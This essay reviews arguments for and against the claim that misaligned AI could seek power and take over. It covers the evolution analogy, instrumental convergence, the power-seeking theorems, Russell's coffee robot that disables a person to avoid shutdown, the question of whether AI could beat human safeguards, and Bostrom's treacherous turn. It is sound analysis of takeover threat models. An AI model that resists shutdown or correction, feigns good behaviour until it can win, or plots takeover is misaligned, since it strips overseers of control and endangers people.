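Long before CoinRun, proponents used a more famous example, human evolution. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving descendants. Our ancestors who liked sweet things ate more ripe fruit, got more energy and left more children, so the taste spread. People inherited a liking for sweetness, but hardly anyone strongly wants to leave as many descendants as possible. Now that factories make ice cream, people eat it until it makes them ill, and they enjoy sex while using contraception.

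Yudkowsky and Soares brought the analogy between evolution and AI training to a wide audience in their 2025 book. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases their lesson from it, which is that knowing what process shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other conditions. Nobody who watched early humans gathering fruit would have predicted a demand for sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories.

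The analogy is also why Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, is not reassured by AI systems' good behaviour so far. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), he remarks that squirrels do not use birth control either, and that this is no evidence about what they would do if they became much smarter.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the analogy between evolution and AI training has no value as evidence. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues that evolution shapes behaviour only indirectly. It selects genes, the genes build a brain with certain inborn rewards, and the brain learns what to value over a lifetime, whereas AI developers work on the network itself. Evolution makes one update per twenty-year generation, while a brain makes about 1.2 billion, even at a conservative two per second.

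Pope also denies that ice cream is a case of a wrongly generalised goal. Each person learns from scratch, and someone who grows up with ice cream gets an inborn reward for eating it. Modern people were not trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to one with ice cream. On this view, ancient and modern humans are two separate training runs on different data, so it is unsurprising that they turned out differently.

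Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run an AI company, Mechanize, and say their critics think its work will destroy the world. They argue that evolution has only a coarse influence on what people want, because a genome contains nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the step-by-step process developers use to train a network, adjusts every weight in it. They compare this to how a child learns, and say you can safely predict that a child raised in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will come to think so too.

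*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from past cases, since the mechanism is never quite the same. That is true, but the difference Pope identifies bears directly on the outcome, so it makes the analogy much weaker. His objection does not apply to CoinRun, where the researchers adjusted the network directly, with no genes in between, and then tested it in new conditions without further training, which Pope says did not happen to humans. The claim that training can produce the wrong goal therefore no longer depends on evolution, and evolution is a bad guide to how often this will happen. The comparison with a child is also imperfect, because children bring inborn social instincts to their lessons, such as wanting other people's approval, and an AI may have nothing equivalent.

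### Inspecting, testing and retraining

Pope and another AI researcher, Nora Belrose, made a general case for optimism in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, reports in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. One of their arguments is that an AI is a "white box", because its developers can see and change every number in it. Soares answered that having these numbers is very different from understanding them. Research into what they mean is slow, and he expects people to learn from it how to make AI more capable before they learn how to align it.

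In a comment under Soares's post, Pope complained that this missed the point. He claimed that gradient descent gives developers far more control than trial and error would, whether or not they understand the result. He is right that this is a different argument, and gradient descent is powerful. But the CoinRun researchers had the same access to every weight. Adjusting the weights gives developers good control over how a system behaves in situations it meets in training, but its behaviour elsewhere depends on how it generalises.

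Developers can also widen the range of those situations by testing a model in millions of them. They can start again from an earlier copy and retrain the model when they find a fault. Barnett and colleagues argue that this is how cars and planes became safe, and that it is already working for AI. Between GPT-1 and GPT-5, language models became far better at following instructions, and no single breakthrough was responsible. Companies released the models, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Millions of people now use AI every day in situations that were not in its training data, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

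Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers repeatedly trained the models to seem friendly, so seeming friendly is little evidence of their goals. Many different goals could lead a system to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues find this reasoning absurd. A co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody would believe it without specific evidence. This is a good answer to anyone who treats each friendly act as a sign of hidden malice. But people trust a co-worker's cookies because they have a lifetime's experience of human beings, and because co-workers are built much as they are. People know far less about AI, though good behaviour in very varied conditions should still be some evidence of an AI's goals.

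The hardest situation to test is one in which the AI really could get away with defying people. Soares expects a clever system to distinguish a simulation of that situation from the real thing. Developers would then have to rely on a theory of how it would behave, and first theories often fail in new conditions, as Newton's did at very high speeds. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* goes further and denies that methods which shape the behaviour of less capable systems will keep smarter ones under control. The improvement that Barnett and colleagues describe is some evidence against this prediction, although those models were not yet capable of taking over. How much this matters depends on whether people could still correct a mistake once models had that capability, which the fourth premise addresses.

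### Knowing what people want and wanting it

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people value, and they can usually tell what a person would want. Belrose and Pope take this as a reason for optimism. Soares thinks they have confused understanding what humans want with caring about it. He says nobody ever doubted that a capable AI could understand this, and that the hard part is getting it to care.

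Training that corrects an AI's false beliefs may not correct its motives. If a system has a false belief about chemistry, its predictions about experiments will be wrong, and training will correct them. But a system that understands human welfare perfectly and is indifferent to it may predict just as well as one that cares, much as a con man can understand his victims very well without caring about them. So a developer cannot assume that a system will acquire good values as it gains knowledge, and has to train for them separately.

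Pope says that this is another misreading. He and Belrose meant that a system can easily learn to base its decisions on human values, as well as learn what they are. If so, a model would become aligned well before it was capable enough to destroy civilisation. Developers train conduct directly by rewarding some answers and not others, and a system that already understands kindness or honesty well could presumably learn to act that way with little further training.

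In a comment on Byrnes's post, the researcher Sam Marks imagines an AI that gets a reward whenever a person presses a thumbs-up button. Suppose that during training the person is happy every time they press it. The AI might come to value people's happiness or the pressing of the button. Marks doesn't think it's obvious which, since a system that knows a lot about the world would find both ideas simple.

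Happiness and the button correspond to the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun, and the remedy is similar. Developers can include training cases where the intended goal and the button require different actions, for instance by rewarding a true answer that the rater would dislike. But they can do this only where they know the right answer themselves, and the argument from power-seeking is about systems whose work people may be unable to check.

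Soares also worries that habits of thought learned from humans could lead a different kind of mind to different conclusions. An AI that learned to think exactly like the mathematician John von Neumann might reason, as he would in its place, that it was not human, that strangers were trying to use it for their own purposes, and that it should first find out what it wanted itself.

Barnett and colleagues think the evidence counts against the idea that training on human text produces something utterly strange. Critics of AI companies cite chatbots that have flattered their users or praised Hitler as signs of something alien underneath, but these are recognisably human vices. An AI with human-like motives could still be dangerous if it were powerful enough. One reader commented under the essay that a single human who became superintelligent might also be a disaster, because that person's preferences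 would differ from everyone else's.

Tarsney mentions that two other philosophers, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, think agents built on language models are easier to align than agents trained by reinforcement learning, because a user can tell them the goal in words. This distinction has become less clear, since developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models.

Pope and Belrose have the better case against the paperclip maximiser, because a model that has learned from human writing and then from human ratings is unlikely to end up with a goal so remote from human concerns. Soares argues more persuasively that we can't assume the model will end up with exactly the goal its makers intended, since the CoinRun result requires only that training fail to distinguish between two goals. But a slight mismatch, like Thorstad's example of an AI that overvalues green tea, is not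 enough to support the argument that AI could end humanity, and neither the experiments nor the analogy with evolution shows that catastrophic errors are the normal result of training.

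## Whether most goals give an AI reason to seek power

The argument's third premise is that people can partly predict what a misaligned AI would do, even though nobody can know its exact goals in advance, because survival, resources and freedom from interference help with nearly every goal. Critics seldom deny that power is useful, but they doubt that an AI would necessarily seek it, and they doubt even more that it would seek enough to endanger everyone.

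### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's instrumental goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) expects sufficiently advanced AI of any design to improve itself, protect its goals from change, protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He calls these tendencies drives because, he says, they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says his nine-year-old nephew could explain to friends why a chess robot should protect itself, while some adults at his lectures stood up, red in the face, and screamed.

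In the talk, Omohundro doubts that barriers would stop an AI from improving itself. If it couldn't edit its own code, it might build another machine to run the modified code.

Omohundro expects AI's preferences to become more consistent as it improves. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving in circles, burning fuel without becoming better off. An AI that found such a loop in its preferences would have reason to remove it. Omohundro concludes that AI will end up maximising expected utility, which means giving every outcome a number, its utility, and choosing the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Tarsney also assumes this in his mathematics but is sceptical of Omohundro's argument for it.

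Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis has two parts. Certain things would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He lists five:

- Self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal.
- Goal preservation, because an agent with different goals would work towards those instead.
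- Cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning and more information lead to better decisions.
- Better technology, because it turns the same materials into more of what the agent wants.
- Resources, because nearly every project uses matter, energy or computing power.

Bostrom allows exceptions to all of these. The case for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends into the future. Software that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy, and an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence itself. His example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

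Bostrom does not assume that a modest goal will keep an AI's demand for resources modest. Suppose an AI wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It could still use more resources to count them again and again, since each check would make it very slightly more certain that it had succeeded. It would continue as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. But Bostrom's case for unlimited expansion applies to an AI that has no serious rivals and has technology that makes expansion easy. He says that competition between powerful agents complicates the argument in ways nobody fully understands.

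### Useful, sought, and sought to a catastrophic degree

Bostrom's definition moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad thinks this hides most of the difficulty, and he separates three claims:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents will seek some power.
3. They will seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently.

Thorstad illustrates the gaps between them with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the idea unappealing, not just because they expect to fail.

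The argument from power-seeking depends on the claim that an AI would have reason to disempower humanity, and the usefulness of power does not establish that claim. An agent may also need only a little power to achieve its goals.

### LeCun, Russell and the coffee robot

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 26 September 2019) that intelligence does not produce a drive for domination "any more than horns do". They wrote that people connect the two because humans evolved as often violent primates whose intelligence helped them gain status and have children, and that AI did not need a survival instinct because it did not go through natural selection. They added that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight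 for dominance when competing for mates.

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and other researchers joined the discussion. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied with the example of a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person.

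Let the coffee be worth 1, and let q be the chance that the person switches the robot off first. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − q. If it presses the button, its expected reward is 1. So for any q above zero,

1 > 1 − q

and the best plan includes pressing the button. Nobody gave the robot a survival instinct, any hatred of people or a desire for power. Russell's example is correct, and it is a good answer to the point about evolution. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) quotes Hinton making a similar argument about subgoals when its writer asked whether Anthropic's Claude has a survival instinct.

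However, the robot presses the button whenever q is above zero only because nothing except coffee counts. LeCun said that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, and compared this to building cars without brakes. Suppose that they subtract a penalty c for harming the person. The robot now presses the button only if

1 − c > 1 − q

or in other words if q is greater than c. If there is a 1% chance that the person will switch it off, a penalty worth a tenth of the coffee is more than enough. Zador's objection works in a similar way. A robot that kills people risks retaliation, which is also a cost, so he doubted that killing would often be the best plan. He added that an all-powerful robot could simply put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

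LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. This fits Bostrom's condition that the goal must extend into the future. LeCun's other replies, such as his suggestion of building specialised machines to stop dangerous ones, were about whether people could win a conflict with AI.

The debate then shifted to whether designers would choose good objectives. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that this proved his point, since a competent company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable because the company had noticed the side effects and changed the objective. The example supports Russell's view that experts can easily choose a bad objective, and LeCun's that they can fix one. But an AI with the goal-preserving tendency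 that Omohundro describes might try to stop people from changing its objective, which Facebook's software did not do.

Bengio, who moderated the discussion, suggested that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem, but Russell would not accept the remaining risk. The AI researcher Alexander Turner often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* he warned that the exchange could disorient newcomers because "confusion hangs thick in the air".

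### The power-seeking theorems

The coffee robot has only one goal, so it cannot show what most goals would lead to. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and colleagues tried to make precise the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek power. In a simple case, an agent can either shut down or stay on and later settle permanently in any one of k other end states. Its goal gives each end state a value, and it wants to reach the one with the highest value.

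Suppose that nobody knows the goal, and that all k + 1 values are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, so that ties essentially never happen. Each end state is then equally likely to be the best. Shutdown is best with probability 1/(k + 1), so

P(staying on is optimal) = k/(k + 1)

If an agent can reach k outcomes by staying on and only one by shutting down, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best for its goal, the chance that staying on is the better choice is 75% when k is 3 and 99% when k is 99. The agent doesn't need to value survival itself. Staying on keeps more outcomes open, and the best one is probably among them.

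The theorems do not require independent draws. Suppose four end states, one of which is shutdown, are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order. Shutdown is worth 3 in six of the 24 possible assignments, and staying on is better in the other eighteen. Turner and colleagues proved a more general result. Suppose one action leads to every state a second action leads to, apart from a relabelling of the states, and perhaps to more, and that no other action leads to either set of states. Then, whatever the values, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states favour the first action as favour the second.

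They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve its goals from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s now, V*(s) is the total reward from the best plan that starts in s, and E is the average over possible goals. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step. If the values in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the choice of three end states has a power of 3/4, the average value of the best of three, while shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single value.

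Even with random goals, the action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action that leads to less power is optimal with probability 2/3, compared with 1/3 for the other. The conditions of the theorem matter because a detour through a more powerful position can waste time.

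The theorems are also about keeping options open, not taking over. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad objects that "power" in their sense is compatible with wanting to benefit humanity or save the whales, since a benevolent agent can also do more good with more options. The theorems help explain why an AI already trying to disempower humanity would resist shutdown, but they do not show that an AI would try to disempower humanity.

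### Why counting goals does not predict trained goals

The figure of 3/4 depends on choosing the agent's goal at random, which developers do not do. If training gave an agent a 99% chance of ranking shutdown highest whenever its operators asked for it, the agent would comply 99% of the time, no matter how many other end states it could reach. The number of end states matters only if each is about equally likely to rank highest.

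Thorstad makes this point with the example of a man who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. He values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to shuffle these values among the outcomes, 18 make some crime his best option, which is the same 3/4 as before. Nobody would conclude from this that the man had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. He got his values from his upbringing, not from a shuffle, and adding more possible crimes to the list would not make him more dangerous.

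Thorstad also asks what would happen if shutdown led to "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour going there. Developers could then make AI safer just by telling it about Dreamland. If this seems absurd because a sophisticated agent would regard all those states as much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

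This is a serious problem for any prediction based on counting. In the example with k = 3, suppose someone describes shutdown as three end states, one for each of three rooms the computer could be in. If the values of these states are also independent draws, the probability that staying on is optimal falls from 3/4 to 3/6, though nothing about the machine has changed.

A random draw would be a reasonable way to express ignorance about an AI's goals if people knew nothing about the AI, but they know what data and rewards its developers used. The theorems are still a useful warning to developers. Few possible goals make shutdown the best outcome, so developers have to aim for an agent that accepts shutdown. How often they would fail depends on training.

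Thorstad thinks even imperfect moral learning would be enough for a superintelligence to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. This argument is less convincing than his point about counting, because an AI might judge shutdown morally better and still not choose it. Soares gives the reasons when he distinguishes understanding what people want from caring about it.

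### Gallow on random desires

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. He finds that a rational agent would then be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. These biases make such choices more likely but don't guarantee them.

A bias of this kind can be quite small. Suppose that an agent can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin flip between C and D, and that the values of the four outcomes are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without a bias, the agent would choose the coin flip a third of the time. It actually does so with probability 7/24, or about 29%, because the flip averages two values and is therefore less likely than a single outcome to be the best of the three options. The agent is biased towards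 leaving less to chance, but nobody could predict much about its behaviour from this.

Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open but doubts that this gives an AI reason to disempower people. Getting rid of people might remove options, because the AI would have fewer agents to interact with. Preferring to have options is also different from preferring to make them as secure as possible.

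Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, value Gallow's work but do not think it undermines the instrumental convergence thesis. Most of his work concerns single decisions, while they expect dangerous power-seeking to involve a series of decisions, in which an early gain in power helps with later ones. They think his brief discussion of such cases is consistent with the thesis.

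### When power is useful by default

Anyone who wants to show that power is useful has to avoid making this true by definition. It would be if "power" just meant the ability to get what you want, as Gallow observes in a passage that Tarsney quotes. Tarsney defines power without mentioning the agent's goals. On this definition, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes.

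Suppose an agent can choose between two positions, and the stronger one offers everything the weaker one does and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the stronger position. If the stronger position extends what the agent can do in every direction, an agent that prefers some outcomes to others is practically certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

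This explains several items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, and under some idealisation a surviving agent could get the same result by doing nothing. Survival therefore offers at least as much as destruction, and usually more. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore it. I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off.

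But real choices usually close some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every case and still predict what an agent with random goals will probably choose. Take four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome a value of 0 and the rest a value of 1, while an agent that is hard to please does the reverse. Their expected utilities are:

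| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from disaster, while an agent with only one good outcome wants a better chance of reaching it. Nobody can rank positions by power in a way that predicts both agents' choices without knowing something about their goals.

The difficulty mostly disappears for an AI that could gain something close to absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power would suit both agents in the table. Tarsney expects it to tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless they already have very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to get it. If future AI systems instead live among many others of similar strength, as powerful people do now, he thinks instrumental convergence may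 be of little use in predicting how they will behave. The third premise is therefore more plausible if a strong form of the first is true, with one AI far ahead of everyone else.

An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines a group of very deferential friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but would go along with any other suggestion. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the toppings, and nobody loses by it. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not defer to each other. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent with random goals would have reason to disempower others.

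He also leaves aside agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. If people knew nothing about an AI's preferences, it would be as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it, so he suspects that the overall tendency to seek power would remain. But developers can try to train an AI to dislike seeking power.

### How much power would be enough

Thorstad mainly objects that no leading defence of instrumental convergence shows that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. The usual informal argument assumes that the AI is misaligned, but to seek that much power, the AI would also need to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value some other goal so highly that achieving it would outweigh the disempowerment.

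Russell has described an AI that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can run more medical trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older model that he calls "far from the best". It refused and said its aim would be to reduce suffering. This is good evidence against the idea that an AI would take every instruction literally and miss the obvious objection. It is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do if it had the chance, since a model can give the right answer in conversation without having the right goals.

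The philosopher Nate Sharadin raises a different objection, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise. A moderate amount of power may serve a goal about as well as an extreme amount, and trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks. An AI might also do better with methods designed for its particular goal than with a general strategy of gathering power.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that seeking power would have only minor drawbacks for an AI far superior to people. They also expect developers to have strong incentives to build AI with open-ended goals. An AI that wants to maximise pleasure would keep finding uses for more resources, whereas one that wants to have fun tonight would soon run out of them. They add that an AI could use specialised methods and still seek power, just as people look after their health in other ways even though drinking water may be the most important thing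 they do to stay alive.

AI might also not have a single clear goal. Training might instead produce a collection of habits that different situations trigger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that highly capable AI would still need to plan, and that a system able to plan would see that power is useful. Even habits could be dangerous if training selected them for being useful. These points show that an AI need not be a perfect maximiser to seek power, but they don't show that a system with many competing tendencies would seek power without limit, which the argument from power-seeking requires.

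They add, following Carlsmith, that many humans would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely. Thorstad thinks most people would not want to. Neither side offers data, and what is true of people might not be true of AI anyway. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say only that the argument is credible, and that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) similarly concludes that the philosophical criticisms "change the empirical burden" without removing the safety concern.

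A simple comparison shows what such evidence would have to be about. Let T be the value that an AI places on the world after a successful takeover, F the value after a failed attempt, and C the value if it goes on cooperating with people. If p is its chance of success, an expected-utility maximiser attempts a takeover only when

p × T + (1 − p) × F > C

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1 (T) and a failed one at 0 (F). If it can get 90% of what it wants by cooperating, it will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success (p) is above 90%, but if cooperating gets it just 10%, any chance above 10% is enough. More capable AI would probably have a higher chance of success, so a goal that was harmless in a weak system might become dangerous in a strong one.

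T, however, covers everything the AI cares about, including people. An AI that values human control of the future and slightly overvalues green tea would lose more from a takeover than it gained in tea, so T is lower than C and a takeover would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to succeed. A takeover makes sense only for an AI that places little value on what people would lose. Instrumental convergence does not explain why an AI would care so little, so the case for expecting such an AI has to come from evidence about training.

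## Whether a misaligned AI could take over before it was corrected

The argument's fourth premise is that a misaligned AI could take over before people corrected it. The AI would need enough power to overcome people trying to stop it, and people would have to miss its faults, or fail to fix them, while they could still switch it off. An AI might be powerful enough in principle to take over but never do so, because its makers caught the problem years earlier.

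### How intelligence could bring power

Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. The journalist Kraus (2025) explains their reasons before disputing them in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Two of the reasons are speed and copying, which are also the advantages of Aaronson's artificial Einstein. The switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons fire, and an AI could copy itself in minutes, whereas people take decades to raise and train an expert.

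An AI without a body would need people to act for it, at least at first. It might persuade them, but it could also pay them with money it had earned or stolen, which wouldn't require superhuman powers of persuasion. In 1970, Good imagined a machine that kept its operators well paid.

A misaligned AI might also invent new technology. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The cavalrymen could not have named the weapons that would kill them, so our failure to think of a way for an AI to win is weak evidence that it couldn't. But the modern army's weapons depend on two centuries of factories, mines and experiments, which a brilliant officer in 1825 could not have replaced by thinking. A superintelligence's chances therefore depend largely on how quickly it could turn its ideas into working equipment.

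### Experiments, obstacles and rivals

In biochemistry, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to rely on simulations, get more out of existing data, build in wide margins for error and use its first experiments to make faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these methods could save a great deal of time, but he doubts they would be easy for an AI only moderately better than people. The first AI in a position to try might well be at that level.

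A takeover would also involve many steps. Kraus thinks the fictional takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's book shows many places where people could block one. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI monitors could read everything a more capable system writes. Suppose a plan has six steps and the AI has a 70% chance of succeeding at each, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the plan is

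0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12

Suppose a misaligned AI's plan to take over has six steps, and each attempt at a step has an independent 70% chance of success. If the AI gets one attempt at each step, its chance of completing the plan is about 12%. If it gets two, its chance at each step rises to 91%, and its chance of completing the plan rises to about 57%. Obstacles therefore work much better when a failed attempt exposes the AI, because people then have a chance to stop it before it tries again.

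Kraus argues that a misaligned superintelligence would also have rivals, since by the time it exists there could be billions of highly competent AI agents as well as billions of people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, and that the agents might cooperate with one another and leave people out. Kraus replies that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent this. Misaligned systems with different goals would also have reason to stop one another from taking over. Copies of a single model would be a weaker safeguard because they would probably share its faults.

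### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest version of these objections in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people and organisations staying in control.

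Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual argument pays too much attention to intelligence and too little to power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but are vastly more powerful because of their knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool, so they think it should be compared with people who use AI. They argue that people could lose control only if capable AI first acquired a lot of power and then used it against them. They would therefore rather stop AI from acquiring that much power, however capable it becomes, while researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly try to make powerful AI safe.

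"AI as Normal Technology" expects slow adoption to give people more time to correct a misaligned AI. It cites a review of about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, which found that most still relied on decades-old statistics. One hospital tool for spotting sepsis looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Electricity took nearly forty years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous.

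The delay gives people time to find faults. A system has to do well at less important decisions before anyone trusts it with an important one. If someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it steals them, its makers will withdraw it long before it runs a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor would add safeguards from other branches of engineering, such as giving each system only the access its task requires and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit.

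They also predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They are unimpressed by tests in which a model persuades people to give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. Their prediction about persuasion would not rule out an AI that got people to help it by making it in their interest to do so.

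Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it raises problems of its own. That is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but it leaves a large gap in any answer to the takeover argument, since armies hold the most direct kind of power.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a point-by-point reply to *AI as Normal Technology* from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It argues that the most eager users will set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. Although hospitals may hesitate over sepsis software, 76% of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. But a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still signs the prescription, so this is evidence that people are adopting AI quickly, not that they are giving up control to it.

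Their better example is the AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research without waiting for hospitals or regulators. The other two adopters that matter most in their scenario are governments and armed forces. They also note that a teenager can learn to drive passably in ten or twenty hours. They think self-driving cars took so long because current AI needs far more practice than people do, and that future AI may not.

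The AI Futures Project argues that there is no reason for the limits of forecasting and persuasion to lie at the human level, the same point Aaronson made about the brain. This doesn't show how far above human level the limits are, or whether reaching them would be enough for a takeover.

The group agrees that safeguards of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would work on AI close to the human level and could buy time, but expects them to fail against far more capable AI. A good password will stop an ordinary criminal but not a foreign intelligence service. Intelligence services themselves do not rely on passwords alone, because their own staff may be disloyal.

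In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no such system should have enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also agreed that AI able to do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and more cheaply, would not be a normal technology if it came within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it that soon, because they think developers could build it only through long experience in the real world.

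Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to the position they set out in *AI as Normal Technology*. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, July 2026) says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that recursively improves itself. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes alignment as one defence among several and calls for more work on society's resilience. *AI as Normal Technology* is therefore a strong argument against a takeover by AI that develops gradually and depends on people to deploy it. It has much less to say about the rapid self-improvement that many proponents fear, except that Narayanan and Kapoor think this unlikely.

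### The first critical try

Engineers make planes safer by finding out why earlier ones crashed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers could not learn from an AI takeover in this way, because nobody would be left in a position to do so. Developers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to take over, and the methods then have to work the first time on one that is strong enough. Kraus reports that they compare this to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth.

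An AI's incentives change as it becomes more capable. If a weak system rebelled, it would fail and its makers would retrain it, so behaving well is its best policy whatever its goals. That is no longer true once a rebellion would succeed. Good behavior from a weak system therefore doesn't show how it would act when it could win, just as an employee's honesty with petty cash while the manager watches doesn't show what they would do with all the company's money and no manager.

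Nor is it enough to succeed once. If each new system strong enough to take over had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of getting through a hundred of them safely would be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Developers would need to make the risk per system extremely small, or use the first safe systems to protect people from later ones.

### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described the most worrying form of this problem, which he called the treacherous turn. A misaligned AI that understands its situation behaves well while it is weak, because good behaviour earns it trust and freedom. It may behave better as it gets smarter, which its makers take as a sign that their methods are working. Once it is strong enough to win, it stops pretending and pursues its own goals.

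The calculation at the end of the previous section shows why an AI's behaviour might change without gradual warning, even if its abilities improve steadily. If success is again worth 1 and failure 0, an AI that values continued cooperation at 0.5 will attempt a takeover only when its chance of success exceeds 50%. If that chance starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month, the AI behaves the same way for fifty months and attempts a takeover in the fifty-first.

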